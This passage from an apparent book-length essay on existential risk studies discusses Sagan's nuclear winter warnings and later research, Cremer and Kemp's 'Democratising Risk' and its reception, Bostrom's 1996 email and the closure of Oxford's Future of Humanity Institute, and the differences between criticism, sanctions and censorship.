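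Gorbachev had many other reasons to want disarmament, including a weak economy and, after April 1986, the Chernobyl accident. In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Zubok considers the threat of nuclear disaster an important stimulus for the new Soviet leaders, but he also credits the worldwide antinuclear movement. He quotes the former foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze recalling scientists' fears of "nuclear disaster", which could refer to blast and radiation as easily as to the cold of a nuclear winter.

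The agreements look little like Sagan's advice. Halting underground tests does not keep soot out of the atmosphere, and the 1991 strategic arms treaty still allowed each side about 6,000 warheads, far more than he thought safe. The journalist Andrew Revkin told The World (2016) that by the time scientists were predicting a milder "nuclear autumn", the idea of nuclear winter "already did the job in a sort of way". That seems to overstate the warning's effect. It probably strengthened a fear that was already pushing both governments towards arms control, but nobody has shown that any treaty depended on it.

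### When to speak

Sagan defended his decision by asking whether, with billions of lives at stake, it is more conservative to assume that things will turn out better than the calculations or worse. He pointed out that scientists had repeatedly underestimated nuclear weapons. In 1954, for example, the bomb in the Bravo test exploded with about twice the expected force, and its fallout reached people on Rongelap, more than 200 kilometres away. His examples were all underestimates, but Manhattan Project scientists had also feared that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and that fear proved groundless.

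Sagan had a better argument, which was that scientists can settle most disputes by collecting more data, but only a nuclear war would provide the decisive data on nuclear winter. Scientists still disagree forty years later, so if he had waited for agreement, he would have stayed silent for the rest of his life. The publicity also sped up the checking. Governments paid for large studies after 1983, and these produced the corrections.

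Those who would rather wait worry about how the public will respond to later warnings. Suppose a scientist thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and that warning people of a real danger does twenty times as much good as a false alarm does harm. She should speak, because the expected good is more than twice the expected harm. But if every scientist reasons this way, nine out of ten such warnings will be false. Listeners may then ignore the true one, which would remove the benefit that justified all ten. False alarms also harm people who had no say in them, such as climate scientists, who use similar models and have to convince the same public.

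It is hard to say how much the nuclear winter warnings damaged scientists' credibility. Decades later the columnist Matt Ridley was still calling nuclear winter a "now discredited theory", which shows that sceptics remember it but not that the wider public trusts scientists any less. Research on the subject faded for nearly two decades, but Ross attributes this to the end of the Cold War.

Beard and Bronson favour modelling extreme disasters and publicising the results, since waiting to observe one would be too harmful. But they admit that questions about the exact size and timing of such risks have no precise answers, and that the public's understandable demand for them has encouraged some people to make claims the facts did not support. They add that few in the field have faced this problem directly. An obvious example of such a claim is Ehrlich's 1968 prediction, made with his wife Anne,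 that overpopulation could lead to "hundreds of millions" of deaths from starvation. Sagan's figure of −25°C was also the kind of single, memorable number the public wants, but the model behind it could support only a wide range.

The demand explains such claims but doesn't excuse them, because an expert can decline to give a precise answer. If the scientist in the example says the chance is 10%, her listeners will expect most warnings of this kind not to come true, and she loses much less when one doesn't. But a careful warning will often reach fewer people than a frightening one, since a magazine editor may find the 10% less exciting and give it less space.

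Sagan could have delayed the *Parade* article by eight weeks, or released the full technical paper on the same day, and lost almost nothing. He could also have printed the range of estimates and explained the correction for the oceans in a sentence or two. Waiting for publication in *Science* would have satisfied some critics but not those who wanted general agreement first, and he was right not to wait for that agreement.

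Sagan answered for his claims. He debated them before Congress in 1984, other scientists tested them in journals, and he and his co-authors published revised figures. In 1992 the National Academy of Sciences declined to elect him. Members vote in secret, and some seem to have held his popular work in general against him. If so, it was a bad penalty, because it would discourage accurate public warnings as much as exaggerated ones. It is better to keep a record of forecasts and bring up the failed ones, as Sagan's critics did with Kuwait, because that penalizes scientists only for being wrong. But critics can rarely do the same to someone who wrongly reassures the public about nuclear war, because only a war would expose the mistake.

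### What scientists know now

Starting in 2007, researchers studied nuclear winter again with modern climate models. Some of them found that even a war between India and Pakistan could cool the planet enough to damage harvests, and that a war between the United States and Russia could still bring temperatures like those of the last ice age. In these models the cold lasts for years, whereas Sagan wrote of months. The 1983 study therefore seems to have overestimated the initial cooling and underestimated how long it would last.

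All these results depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. A 2026 study from the University of Exeter, which Piacente (2026) describes in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar*, examined a nuclear conflict on the border between Ukraine and Russia. The researchers calculated that the northern hemisphere would cool by about 1°C on average in the first year, with drops of up to 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States, and that the disturbance would last about six years. But they assumed that five million tonnes of soot would reach the stratosphere, a standard figure in such studies, and did not calculate whether a war would put it there.

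At the request of Congress, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviewed every step from explosion to famine. The committee did no modelling of its own, and its task excluded fallout. It found that many earlier studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than the world now has, and proposed that modellers start from scenarios with 2,000, 400, 150 and one. Uncertainty accumulates from step to step, and the committee considered it greatest for the fires and for how people would respond. Researchers know little about how much of a modern city would burn, whether rubble would smother the flames, or how much soot would wash out of the rising smoke.

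According to Ross, studies largely agree that a lot of soot at high altitude would cause substantial cooling worldwide, but they disagree about whether that much soot would get that high. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe effects, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly don't. Ross suspects the laboratories' motives. But many of the civilian scientists want disarmament, so their motives could be questioned too, and neither side's motives are evidence of how high soot rises.

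Better measurements might help scientists agree. Toon, who is still working on the problem, wants researchers to measure the smoke from burning buildings, which apparently nobody has done. The Academies recommended that agencies pay for groups to run different models on the same scenarios and compare the results. By October 2026 no federal agency had set up a research programme, according to CISAC's announcement of a lecture by Toon, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026).

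The United Nations is preparing its own assessment, the first since 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly created a panel of 21 experts to study the effects of nuclear war, including the fallout that the American committee left out. UNA-UK reports that 144 countries supported it. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* reports that France, Russia and Britain voted against it and the United States abstained. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* says the panel will report in 2027. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) said its work was still under way in November.

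One of the panel's deputy chairs, Masao Tomonaga, is a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki. When the panel first met in September 2025, he told reporters that it hoped to influence nuclear states by showing that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025). Few people have a better right to warn about nuclear weapons, but the panel had not yet done its study. If it finds that a nuclear war would kill billions of people but leave survivors, even that will seem reassuring compared with his prediction.

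## Criticising the field from within: "Democratising Risk"

Unlike Sagan's critics, who did not rely on him for their salaries, people who criticise existential risk studies from inside often depend on the institutes and donors they are criticising. In December 2021 two early-career researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, published "Democratising Risk", which attacked the field's most influential way of thinking. Cremer reported that senior colleagues had tried to stop them, mostly because they feared the paper would offend funders.

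### The "techno-utopian approach"

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) uses the term "techno-utopian approach" for the combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism treats bringing more happy people into existence as a gain, and strong longtermism holds that in at least some situations we should do whatever we expect to be best for the far future. Someone who holds all three beliefs will see a vast posthuman civilisation as humanity's proper goal, and failing to reach it as an existential catastrophe.

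Cremer and Kemp accept that not every author in the field agrees with every part of this approach. They compare their label to "capitalism", a useful word even though capitalist countries differ. To show that the approach dominates, they point to the field's best-known books and to citation counts. In May 2021 two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper proposing a different framework had 24. They rightly call the comparison imperfect. Bostrom's papers had years longer to collect citations, and many people cite work they disagree with.

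Cremer and Kemp's best example comes from Bostrom's 2013 classification, which counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. People could live sustainably and fairly for the next billion years and still count as victims of one, as would people wiped out by a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would reject this, but they have little direct evidence. They cite two surveys, neither of which shows what the world's population wants. In one, 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians. The other, from 2007, covered 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of whom were men.

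Cremer and Kemp object to the influence of an unpopular view, though they don't deny that it could be correct. Scholars in the field advise the British government, and their ideas appear in a report by the UN Secretary-General, so a small group's values could shape decisions that affect everybody.

Toby Ord tried to avoid this problem in his book *The Precipice* by leaving humanity's "potential" open. He proposed that people first reduce existential risk to a low level and then hold a "Long Reflection" about the future they want. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell what threatens humanity's potential without knowing what it is. This objection has little force against counting extinction as a threat, since extinction rules out every future people might want. It is a good objection to calling technological stagnation a catastrophe before people have decided how much technology they want.

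### How the field could add to the danger

If people believe that extinction is at stake, almost any emergency measure can seem justified. Cremer and Kemp mention the American decision to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even allowing for the severity of the disaster. (Governments may also use more of these powers when a disaster is going badly.)

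Cremer and Kemp's main example from within the field is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future technology might destroy civilisation unless governments become much better at preventing it. Bostrom suggested that prevention could require constant worldwide surveillance, perhaps with everyone wearing a tag fitted with cameras and microphones. Cremer and Kemp fear an aspiring autocrat would find the argument useful.

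Cremer and Kemp also complain that the field treats technological progress as unstoppable. Its scholars often recommend "differential technological development", speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, when a ban might be simpler. They noticed that the field was more willing to stop dangerous biology than to stop AI, and suspected that this was because techno-utopians need AI for the future they want. In one respect the criticism is less accurate now, since the Future of Life Institute has asked for a pause in AI development and MIRI wants governments to stop work on superintelligence.

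Cremer and Kemp propose that researchers study the probability of catastrophes separately from the ethics of possible futures, and state their moral assumptions openly. They want the field to borrow methods from climate science and disaster research, which examine how a hazard interacts with a society's weaknesses. They also want it to recruit people with more varied backgrounds and put policy recommendations before citizens' assemblies.

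The proposal to separate risk from ethics is sensible and easy to adopt. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, and separate estimates for the two would prevent this confusion. The argument for citizens' assemblies is weaker. Cremer and Kemp cite research suggesting that diverse groups solve problems better and that democracies prevent famines, but a democracy gave one person control of its nuclear weapons. Assemblies also can't include future generations. They seem well suited to deciding whether people would accept more surveillance in return for a lower risk of pandemics, but not to estimating how high soot rises.

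Cremer and Kemp (2024) republished *Democratising Risk* as a book chapter with a harsher summary at the front. In the 2021 abstract, they wrote that existing approaches "perhaps even run the risk of increasing harm". In the new summary, they say that the field "currently poses a high level of 'response risk'", meaning that it could recommend responses that do more harm than good, and they call this an existential risk in its own right. They also say that the techno-utopian approach serves the interests of elites who contribute to existential risk. The opening sections are otherwise nearly the same, including the count of 1,046 citations, so they offer no new evidence for the stronger charges.

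### What Cremer says happened

Speaking for herself and Kemp, Cremer described the paper's reception among colleagues in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021). She wrote that the published paper was version 28, that more than 20 people had reviewed it, and that she and Kemp had chosen about half of them because they were likely to be sceptical. She said they had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in arguments over whether to publish, whether funders would turn against them and their institutions, and whether the people they criticised would be upset.

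According to Cremer's post, some colleagues told the authors that the field already welcomed criticism, then tried to prevent them from publishing. These colleagues, often senior scholars, said in private that researchers who criticised central figures in effective altruism could lose funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy, which supported much of the field. Cremer added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." Other effective altruists thanked the authors privately, and some asked not to be named.

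Cremer withheld the names of the senior scholars to protect their privacy, so outsiders can't ask them for their side. One commenter asked how they had tried to prevent publication. The answer matters because a mentor advising a student to wait is very different from one threatening to withdraw a reference.

Readers later learned that Émile Torres, by then a prominent critic of longtermism, had written an early draft with Kemp. One commenter thought this made the authors' assurances about their intentions less candid. Cremer, writing on the EA Forum as CarlaZoeC, replied that she and Kemp had wanted a different tone and content from Torres, and had worried that effective altruists would dismiss the arguments if Torres's name was on them. She said the reactions she had described came from people who knew nothing about the early draft. She also wrote that effective altruists had been kind to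 her since publication, so most of the harm she reported came before the paper appeared.

### The replies

Several funders replied to the post in the comments. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, wrote that the authors' experience pained him and offered to fund or encourage detailed criticism of the movement's ideas. A commenter speaking for Open Philanthropy said that whoever had warned the authors about angry funders did not speak for the foundation. The head of EA Funds, another grantmaker, was also interested in funding critiques.

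A commenter who was about to start work at Open Philanthropy argued that the authors' own institutions had little to fear. The foundation had steadily funded the Oxford institute, whose researchers disagreed about many things, and he found it inconceivable that it would stop over one paper. The Cambridge centre did not appear in the foundation's list of grants, so it had no such money to lose. He made this prediction soon after publication, but nobody in the discussion gave an example of a grant lost through criticism. (The Oxford institute's closure in 2024 had other causes.) Cremer agreed that she had seen no evidence to justify the senior scholars' fear, and said her own dealings with Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite.

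Some reviewers told Cremer and Kemp that the techno-utopian approach did not exist, or did not dominate. The "third wave" that Beard and Torres describe partly supports the reviewers, since its members share no single ethical theory. But a field can contain many minority views and still have a dominant one. Cremer and Kemp were probably right that the techno-utopian approach dominates the field's most widely read work, although the reviewers were probably also right that people in the field hold a range of views.

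Other critics argued that one can reach the field's priorities without techno-utopian premises. One imagined a person who wants eight billion ordinary humans to go on living on Earth for 100,000 years, but who gives future generations only 1% of the weight of the present one. If people live for 80 years, about ten trillion would live during that time, and at 1% each they would count for as much as 100 billion people today, or about twelve times the present population. This person would still care a great deal about preventing extinction. But Cremer and Kemp had already accepted that many moral theories condemn extinction, and the example doesn't show that such a person would regard technological stagnation as a catastrophe or accept mass surveillance to avoid one.

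Critics also had fair complaints about the paper's quality. A commenter called Rubi said it covered too much and often asserted that a case existed without making it. In particular, Cremer and Kemp wrote that it was "unclear" why differential technological development was better than a ban, but did not discuss the arguments that it is. Cremer replied that the paper was more like a research agenda, and that nobody expected more orthodox papers to answer every possible objection. It is reasonable to leave minor objections unanswered, but this one was central to Cremer and Kemp's case, and they had consulted reviewers who could have explained it.

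Another commenter said "Democratising Risk" misrepresented Bostrom, who had presented the vulnerable world as a hypothesis and discussed the dangers of surveillance at some length. Cremer answered that readers' impressions mattered more than Bostrom's intentions, and noted that he had published the article in a policy journal with a box of policy implications. She had a good point about the box, but she could have made it and still told readers that Bostrom's argument was conditional.

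### Fear without a threat

Rubi also wrote that a field is in trouble if people lose funding for criticising its dominant view, but that a funder can legitimately stop supporting bad criticism. Both statements seem right. But, as Rubi acknowledged, funders who hold the dominant view have to judge which criticisms are bad. They may sincerely find a critic's reasoning weak because they dislike its conclusion.

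Funders' records could provide some evidence of bias against critics. Suppose a foundation normally accepts 30% of applications and ten known critics apply. Accepting only two would be very weak evidence of bias, because an unbiased funder would accept two or fewer about 38% of the time. Accepting none would be more suspicious, since that would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. An internal note that cited someone's criticism as a reason for refusal would be stronger evidence. A foundation could also test itself by giving reviewers equally careful proposals that reach opposite conclusions and comparing the scores.

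Critics who have spoken out without being punished would be harder to learn from. They may have felt safe because they had permanent jobs or other income, so their experience is weak evidence of what would happen to a junior researcher on a one-year contract.

Fear of losing funding can deter criticism even if no funder would ever punish it. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that publishing a critical paper will lose her the grant that pays her salary. She would bear that loss herself, while most of the benefit of a better field would go to other people. So she may well keep quiet, and her director, who has ten salaries to protect, may advise her to. The funder might have welcomed the paper, but won't know that either of them was worried.

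Cremer described something similar in the discussion. She thought Open Philanthropy might be behaving perfectly well while people lower down, who influenced junior researchers' jobs and grants, acted as if it would not. If she is right, junior critics had good reason to fear their seniors, though no proven reason to fear the foundation, and a public reassurance from the foundation would help only if those seniors believed it.

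The chilling effect may also affect people who defend the majority view. Rubi commented under a nickname, which another user found suspicious. That user brought up a Cambridge researcher, who then had to deny being Rubi. The user was also anonymous, and explained that openly disagreeing with the status quo would probably ruin any chance of a job or grant in effective altruism.

### Four proposed remedies

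Cremer's post ended with a list of reforms for effective altruism, including money for critics, protection for whistleblowers, open funding decisions and more bottom-up control over how funders distribute money. She later discussed the list with MacAskill. She says she then emailed him to suggest research and small trials, that he said he was busy and would pass it to his team, and that she heard nothing more. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022. Cremer says MacAskill then wrote that he had been wrong to give such measures low priority.

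Effective altruists ran a contest for critical essays in 2022 and awarded about $120,000 in prizes. Contests like this probably encourage people who already want to write, and they show that criticism is respectable. But a prize is a single payment and doesn't secure a critic's employment for the following year. A multi-year grant awarded by people outside the movement would give her more security.

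Whistleblower protection would have done little for Cremer and Kemp, who were disputing a theory rather than reporting misconduct. It usually protects employees from dismissal, but it can't stop a mentor from ending a friendship or a foundation from preferring another applicant. It would be more useful to someone who knew of fraud, and Cremer argues that it might have led somebody to raise the alarm about FTX sooner, though she does not claim that her reforms would have prevented the collapse. One commenter asked whether she wanted a scheme in each organisation or one for the whole movement. She left such details to the organisations, and there is no sign that anyone has set up a movement-wide scheme.

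Open Philanthropy was already disclosing many of its grants in a public database when the paper appeared. Cremer and Kemp used the database to add up the foundation's spending on AI and biosecurity, and their critic used it to check whether the Cambridge centre had received anything. But a list of successful applicants can't show whether a foundation turns critics away. To show that, the foundation would also have to publish anonymous figures on rejected applications or let an outside auditor read the applications. Grantmakers might respond by writing vaguer reasons for their decisions, and some rejected applicants would still recognise themselves in the figures.

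The FTX Future Fund tried letting more people allocate money by giving individuals their own grant budgets. Cremer welcomed this but complained that, as far as she knew, the fund had collected no data on how well it worked. The experiment ended when FTX collapsed, without showing whether these individuals chose better or more varied projects than ordinary grantmakers would have. A larger obstacle to sharing these decisions is that most big funders in the field are private foundations. Cremer called for breaking them up, and a commenter reasonably asked who was supposed to do it.

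Having more funders would help critics most if the funders judged independently. If five independent funders each have a 50% chance of rejecting a sound criticism, the chance that all five reject it is about 3%. But having more funders also worsens the unilateralist's curse, because a dangerous project needs only one funder to approve it by mistake. Adding funders is therefore a good way to support unpopular essays, which do little harm if they are wrong, but a poor way to fund risky experiments on pathogens.

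### The statement on pluralism

In May 2023 the institutes that had employed Cremer and Kemp held a joint workshop on pluralism, and 18 participants signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, published that August. The statement, written mainly by Gideon Futerman of Oxford, calls for a wider range of methods, disciplines, moral views and countries in the field. It also asks that the power to support different approaches not rest with a few funders. Signatories included Anders Sandberg, a longtime colleague of Bostrom's, which suggests that the complaint had spread beyond a couple of junior researchers. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published its own *GCRI Statement on Pluralism in the Field of Global Catastrophic Risk*, which also supports a range of views.

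The signatories argue that evidence about existential risk is too thin to justify a single approach, so the field should pursue several. They also expect disagreement to produce ideas that nobody would have had alone. They admit that pluralism would take time and money, require influential people to give up power, cause more conflict and make it harder for the field to agree quickly on priorities.

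The slower agreement is less of a loss if the evidence is thin, because researchers who agree quickly may only be agreeing on a guess. It is more serious when a government needs advice within months. The signatories hope that people can then agree on what to do without agreeing on why, and sometimes they can. A techno-utopian and a disaster researcher can both oppose creating mirror bacteria, even if one is worried about the far future and the other about next year's food supply. Agreeing on whether to delay superintelligence would be much harder, because the techno-utopian may regard a long delay as a catastrophe.

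Critics on the forum doubted that the signatories wanted every kind of diversity. One wrote that appeals for diversity there had really been attempts to fold effective altruism into left-wing movements, and that nobody was asking for more Trump supporters. Futerman objected to the accusation of bad faith and pointed to the variety of people who had signed. He has also said he would be interested in a conservative political philosophy of existential risk, in the tradition of Edmund Burke. But the disciplines the statement names as neglected, such as anthropology, sociology and peace studies, would probably not bring in many conservatives.

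Another commenter, who seemed to know the Cambridge centre well, said that its most visible dissenters held views that many of its staff rejected or did not care about. The commenter thought their activism drew attention away from quieter kinds of dissent, and that the same could happen on a larger scale in a pluralistic field. Futerman agreed that this was a problem, admitted that he was fairly loud himself, and hoped that spreading the power to fund research would help.

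New funders would help only if they looked beyond the people who were already asking for money. A foundation could reserve part of its budget for approaches with few advocates and ask specialists from outside the field to judge the proposals, though it would still have to leave some approaches out. One reader asked the signatories to list the views that deserved more attention and those that should stay marginal. Futerman defended the statement's vagueness as a way of opening the discussion, but a list would have given their critics specific claims to dispute.

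## Offensive speech and an institute's standing: Bostrom's email and the end of the Future of Humanity Institute

Cremer and Kemp's colleagues feared that funders would punish criticism of the field's leading ideas. Just over a year later, Nick Bostrom, the philosopher behind many of those ideas, was in trouble over a racist email that he had sent as a student in 1996 and published in January 2023. In April 2024 Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, which he still directed.

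### The email and the apology

Bostrom sent the email to the Extropians list, an unmoderated online discussion group popular with transhumanists. It was part of an exchange about offensive ways of communicating, which Ough describes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024). Bostrom, then 23, wrote that he liked blunt statements. As an example, he gave a crude claim that black people are less intelligent than white people, and added that he thought it was true. He said he did not dislike black people, but that most listeners would take the sentence as hatred, and he used a racial slur to show what they would hear.

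Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism who had worked on an early draft of "Democratising Risk", found the message in the list's archive. Bostrom heard that someone was about to publish it and posted it himself on 9 January 2023. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he called the message disgusting and said he had first apologised for it within 24 hours of sending it. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care is deeply unfair and sometimes leads to differences in cognitive ability. He left it to experts to debate whether genes also contribute to differences between groups. He rejected eugenics in the usual sense of the word but favoured giving parents wide choice in the genetic screening of embryos.

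Bostrom also wrote that the email did not accurately represent his views "then or now". That is hard to reconcile with the email itself, in which he said he believed the claim. He did not explain the discrepancy, so readers had some reason to doubt the apology.

### Reactions among effective altruists

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs many of the movement's events, condemned Bostrom's words and said the movement rests on the belief that all people count equally. Hardly anyone on the EA Forum defended the email, but people argued at length about the apology. One thread listed on the forum's *Bostrom apology* page drew 211 comments.

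A forum post called *Does EA understand how to apologize for things?* argued that readers should not grade an apology on its scientific accuracy. It said that a good apology acknowledges the offence, explains it, expresses remorse and offers to make amends, and that a digression on eugenics does none of these. Another post, *Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, complained that Bostrom seemed to be limiting the damage to himself and might still hold the view in the email to some degree. But a commenter on *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* thought the critics were asking him to lie about ambiguous evidence because of something he had said 25 years earlier.

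Bostrom could hardly have avoided the subject, since the email made a factual claim. But he could have said in one sentence that he no longer believed the claim, or that he didn't know whether it was true, and left out the discussion of embryos. Declining to answer a question outside one's field is reasonable, but it looks evasive from someone who once answered it with confidence.

In *A personal response*, Habiba Banu said that she found debating race and IQ exceptionally hard and did not plan to discuss the subject at length. She had almost never posted on the forum, even about uncontroversial things. So some people felt unable to join a debate that others defended as free inquiry.

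### Oxford's inquiry

Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and he could not contact his colleagues or do any work for the institute during that time. On 10 August 2023 the university told him, "we do not consider you to be a racist". It also accepted that his apology was sincere, and he went back to work. Bostrom added the passage containing the university's statement to the apology, but the passage has a cut in the middle and gives little of the reasoning behind the finding.

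The suspension also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Ough reports that the university refused to discuss the future of the institute's staff with them because that was a matter for their director, even though it had forbidden him to speak to them. Oxford could have avoided this by naming an acting director with authority to negotiate.

### Did the email close the institute?

The institute was in serious difficulty long before the email became public. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that it had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave the institute £13.3 million, in the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. Much of the money went unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process new appointments and then, in 2020, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023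 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The Future of Humanity Institute's own closing statement gives the same dates and attributes the closure to "increasing administrative headwinds".

The freeze began in 2020, so it cannot have been a response to an email that surfaced in 2023. It was also enough to shrink the institute drastically. Researchers had contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimated that about 30% were offered an extension. At that rate, an institute of 40 people would have about 12 left after three years if it couldn't hire anyone. Oxford allowed occasional appointments, but by June 2022 the staff had shrunk to its 2017 size.

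The email could still have influenced the decision not to renew the contracts, which came only months after the inquiry ended. Bostrom told Ough that he had asked about this and that the university denied any connection, saying it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. Oxford has not contradicted him, though a university would have reasons to deny such a link even if it existed. In public, Oxford said only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided on closure after doing so, according to the Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute* (2024).

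It seems more likely that the email made the institute harder to rescue. Senior staff discussed hiring a chief executive, moving the institute to the physics faculty or one of the colleges, or leaving Oxford. Any new host would have been associated with the scandal, and for part of 2023 the director could not join the talks. But there is no evidence that any of these plans would have succeeded without the email.

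Oxford has never explained the original freeze. Staff blamed a rigid bureaucracy. They joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small approved grant into the institute's account. During the pandemic, a donor offered to pay for worldwide forecasts of the second wave of Covid, but staff found it too difficult to get the university to accept the money, so the work was never expanded.

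Former staff also blame the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once its administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote in his 2021 resignation letter that Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg admits that the institute invested too little in those relations. In the chapter *The Misfit Prodigy* in Ough (2025), Cremer calls Bostrom's leadership autocratic and says his stubbornness suited a philosopher better than the head of an institute in a political environment. According to the same chapter, many staff at a brainstorming session in 2019 named administrative trouble as a threat to the institute's existence.

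The faculty does not seem to have objected to research on the long-term future. The Global Priorities Institute, which also did such research but published more conventional philosophy, outlasted Bostrom's institute in the same faculty. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new laboratory in the faculty for "big-picture thinking" about AI. Both facts count somewhat against the theory that Oxford was trying to distance itself from longtermism after the scandal, and they fit a quarrel over management better.

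Bostrom had a generous donor and could choose his research questions, but the faculty controlled whether he could hire anyone to work on them. It could therefore end the institute's work without disputing any of its papers. This limited the institute's independence, almost regardless of which side was more to blame.

### The Cambridge statement

On 11 March 2024, five weeks before the closure, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2024) published a statement on the goals and values of the field. The 27 signatories included Martin Rees, Luke Kemp and the Oxford institute's Toby Ord, all signing as individuals. The statement does not mention Bostrom or any event that prompted it, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a verdict on him.

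The signatories give a historical reason. Eminent academics once predicted famines that would kill hundreds of millions, and others warned that humanity would "degenerate". The campaigns that followed greatly harmed people whom the authorities considered unfit to make their own decisions about having children, and left many others suspicious of scientists who claim to be helping humanity. The signatories conclude that people who lead efforts against global threats must maintain "high standards of openness and accountability in process, evidence, and reasoning", above all when they speak as scientists. They also ask for a wider range of perspectives, as the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* does, and add that everyone must have a say in how society responds to a threat.

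This is a good account of why a field that predicts catastrophes should be careful about race and reproduction. But it doesn't create accountability in Bovens's sense, because it doesn't specify who could question researchers or what consequences they would face for falling short. It also gives no guidance on what an institute should do when a leading member says something offensive.

### Whom to invite: Manifest 2024

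In June 2024 people from Manifold, a company that runs prediction markets, held a forecasting conference called Manifest in Berkeley, California. The speakers included Richard Hanania, a political writer who had earlier worked with Manifold on a forecasting tournament. In 2023 HuffPost revealed that he had written for white supremacist websites under a pseudonym in the early 2010s. He said he no longer held those views, but critics found much of his later writing on race objectionable too. After the conference, the Guardian reported that he and other speakers with links to eugenics or to claims about race and intelligence had appeared there.

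Some effective altruists argued on their forum that the organisers should not have invited these people, and that their presence would keep others away. Austin Chen, one of the organisers, defended the invitations. Inviting someone to speak about forecasting does not mean endorsing everything they have written, and an organiser who drops a guest under pressure can expect further demands.

Bostrom already had a job at Oxford, and the university had to decide whether he had done something that justified interfering with it. Nobody has a right to speak at Manifest, and the organisers could invite only a few people. Declining to invite a writer is therefore a much smaller penalty than dismissing him from a job. Withdrawing an invitation falls somewhere in between, because the speaker has made plans and people will know why he is missing.

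Organisers also get a misleading picture of the effects. Suppose a speaker attracts 20 extra people and keeps 30 others away. The organisers will meet the 20, who will probably say in the feedback survey that they enjoyed the event. To learn about the 30, the organisers would have to ask people who didn't come.

### Who leaves and who keeps quiet

The case for refusing to tolerate such speech is stronger in existential risk studies than in most fields, because researchers in the field claim to act for all of humanity. They discuss whose lives to protect and what kind of people should exist in future. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks listed "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intellectually gifted people will have more children, although he thought the process too slow to matter. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* (2023)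 notes that critics had called longtermist thought eugenicist because of this concern. Torres called the institute's work "eugenics on steroids", according to Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* (2024).

That goes too far as a description of an institute that mostly studied other things. But a black student who reads the email may wonder whether she would be welcome, even if she rejects Torres's theory. If she chooses another subject, the field loses her ideas without anyone in it knowing. The field already has very few authors in Africa, so losing more people this way would hurt it, and governments there may reasonably ask why they should trust its advice.

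Opponents of sanctions worry about the researchers who stay. Someone who studies extinction may have to consider whether universal surveillance would be justified, or whether it would be bad for machines to replace us. If institutions punish offensive conclusions, the conclusions researchers do publish become less informative. Suppose twenty experts declare a technology safe, but any of them would have lost her job for saying otherwise. Their agreement gives the public very little evidence that the technology is safe, even if all twenty are sincere.

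Onlookers also can't tell whether an institution is punishing the slur, the claim about intelligence or the clumsy apology, so a cautious researcher will avoid anything close to any of them, including legitimate work on the ethics of embryo screening. When the evidence is a student's message from 26 years earlier, whoever searches the archive also influences who gets punished. Torres, who searched this one, was a determined opponent of longtermism, and nobody was searching the old emails of every other Oxford professor.

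Part of this conflict is avoidable. Slurs add nothing to an argument, so an institute can forbid them, along with abuse of colleagues, without ruling out any conclusion. It can leave even unwelcome claims to be answered by criticism. Under such a rule, Bostrom would have faced little beyond severe criticism for the email, because he sent it before he had any colleagues at Oxford and said he had apologised at the time.

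The rule doesn't help with a courteous, carefully footnoted paper arguing that some races are innately less intelligent. Many people would find it harder to work with its author than with someone who had once used a slur and regretted it. If an institute keeps the author, it will lose some of those people, but if it dismisses him, others will learn to hide their conclusions. It can lose fewer people by requiring strong evidence for claims that could do so much harm, as long as it applies the same standard to equally harmful claims that its members like.

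### Criticism, sanctions and censorship

Criticism, sanctions and censorship affect a speaker very differently, although people often call any unpleasant response to speech "censorship". Critics say that a speaker was wrong or behaved badly, and leave him free to answer. Someone who imposes a sanction uses authority over the speaker to take something away, such as his post or his place at a conference. A censor stops him from publishing, or stops other people from reading what he wrote.

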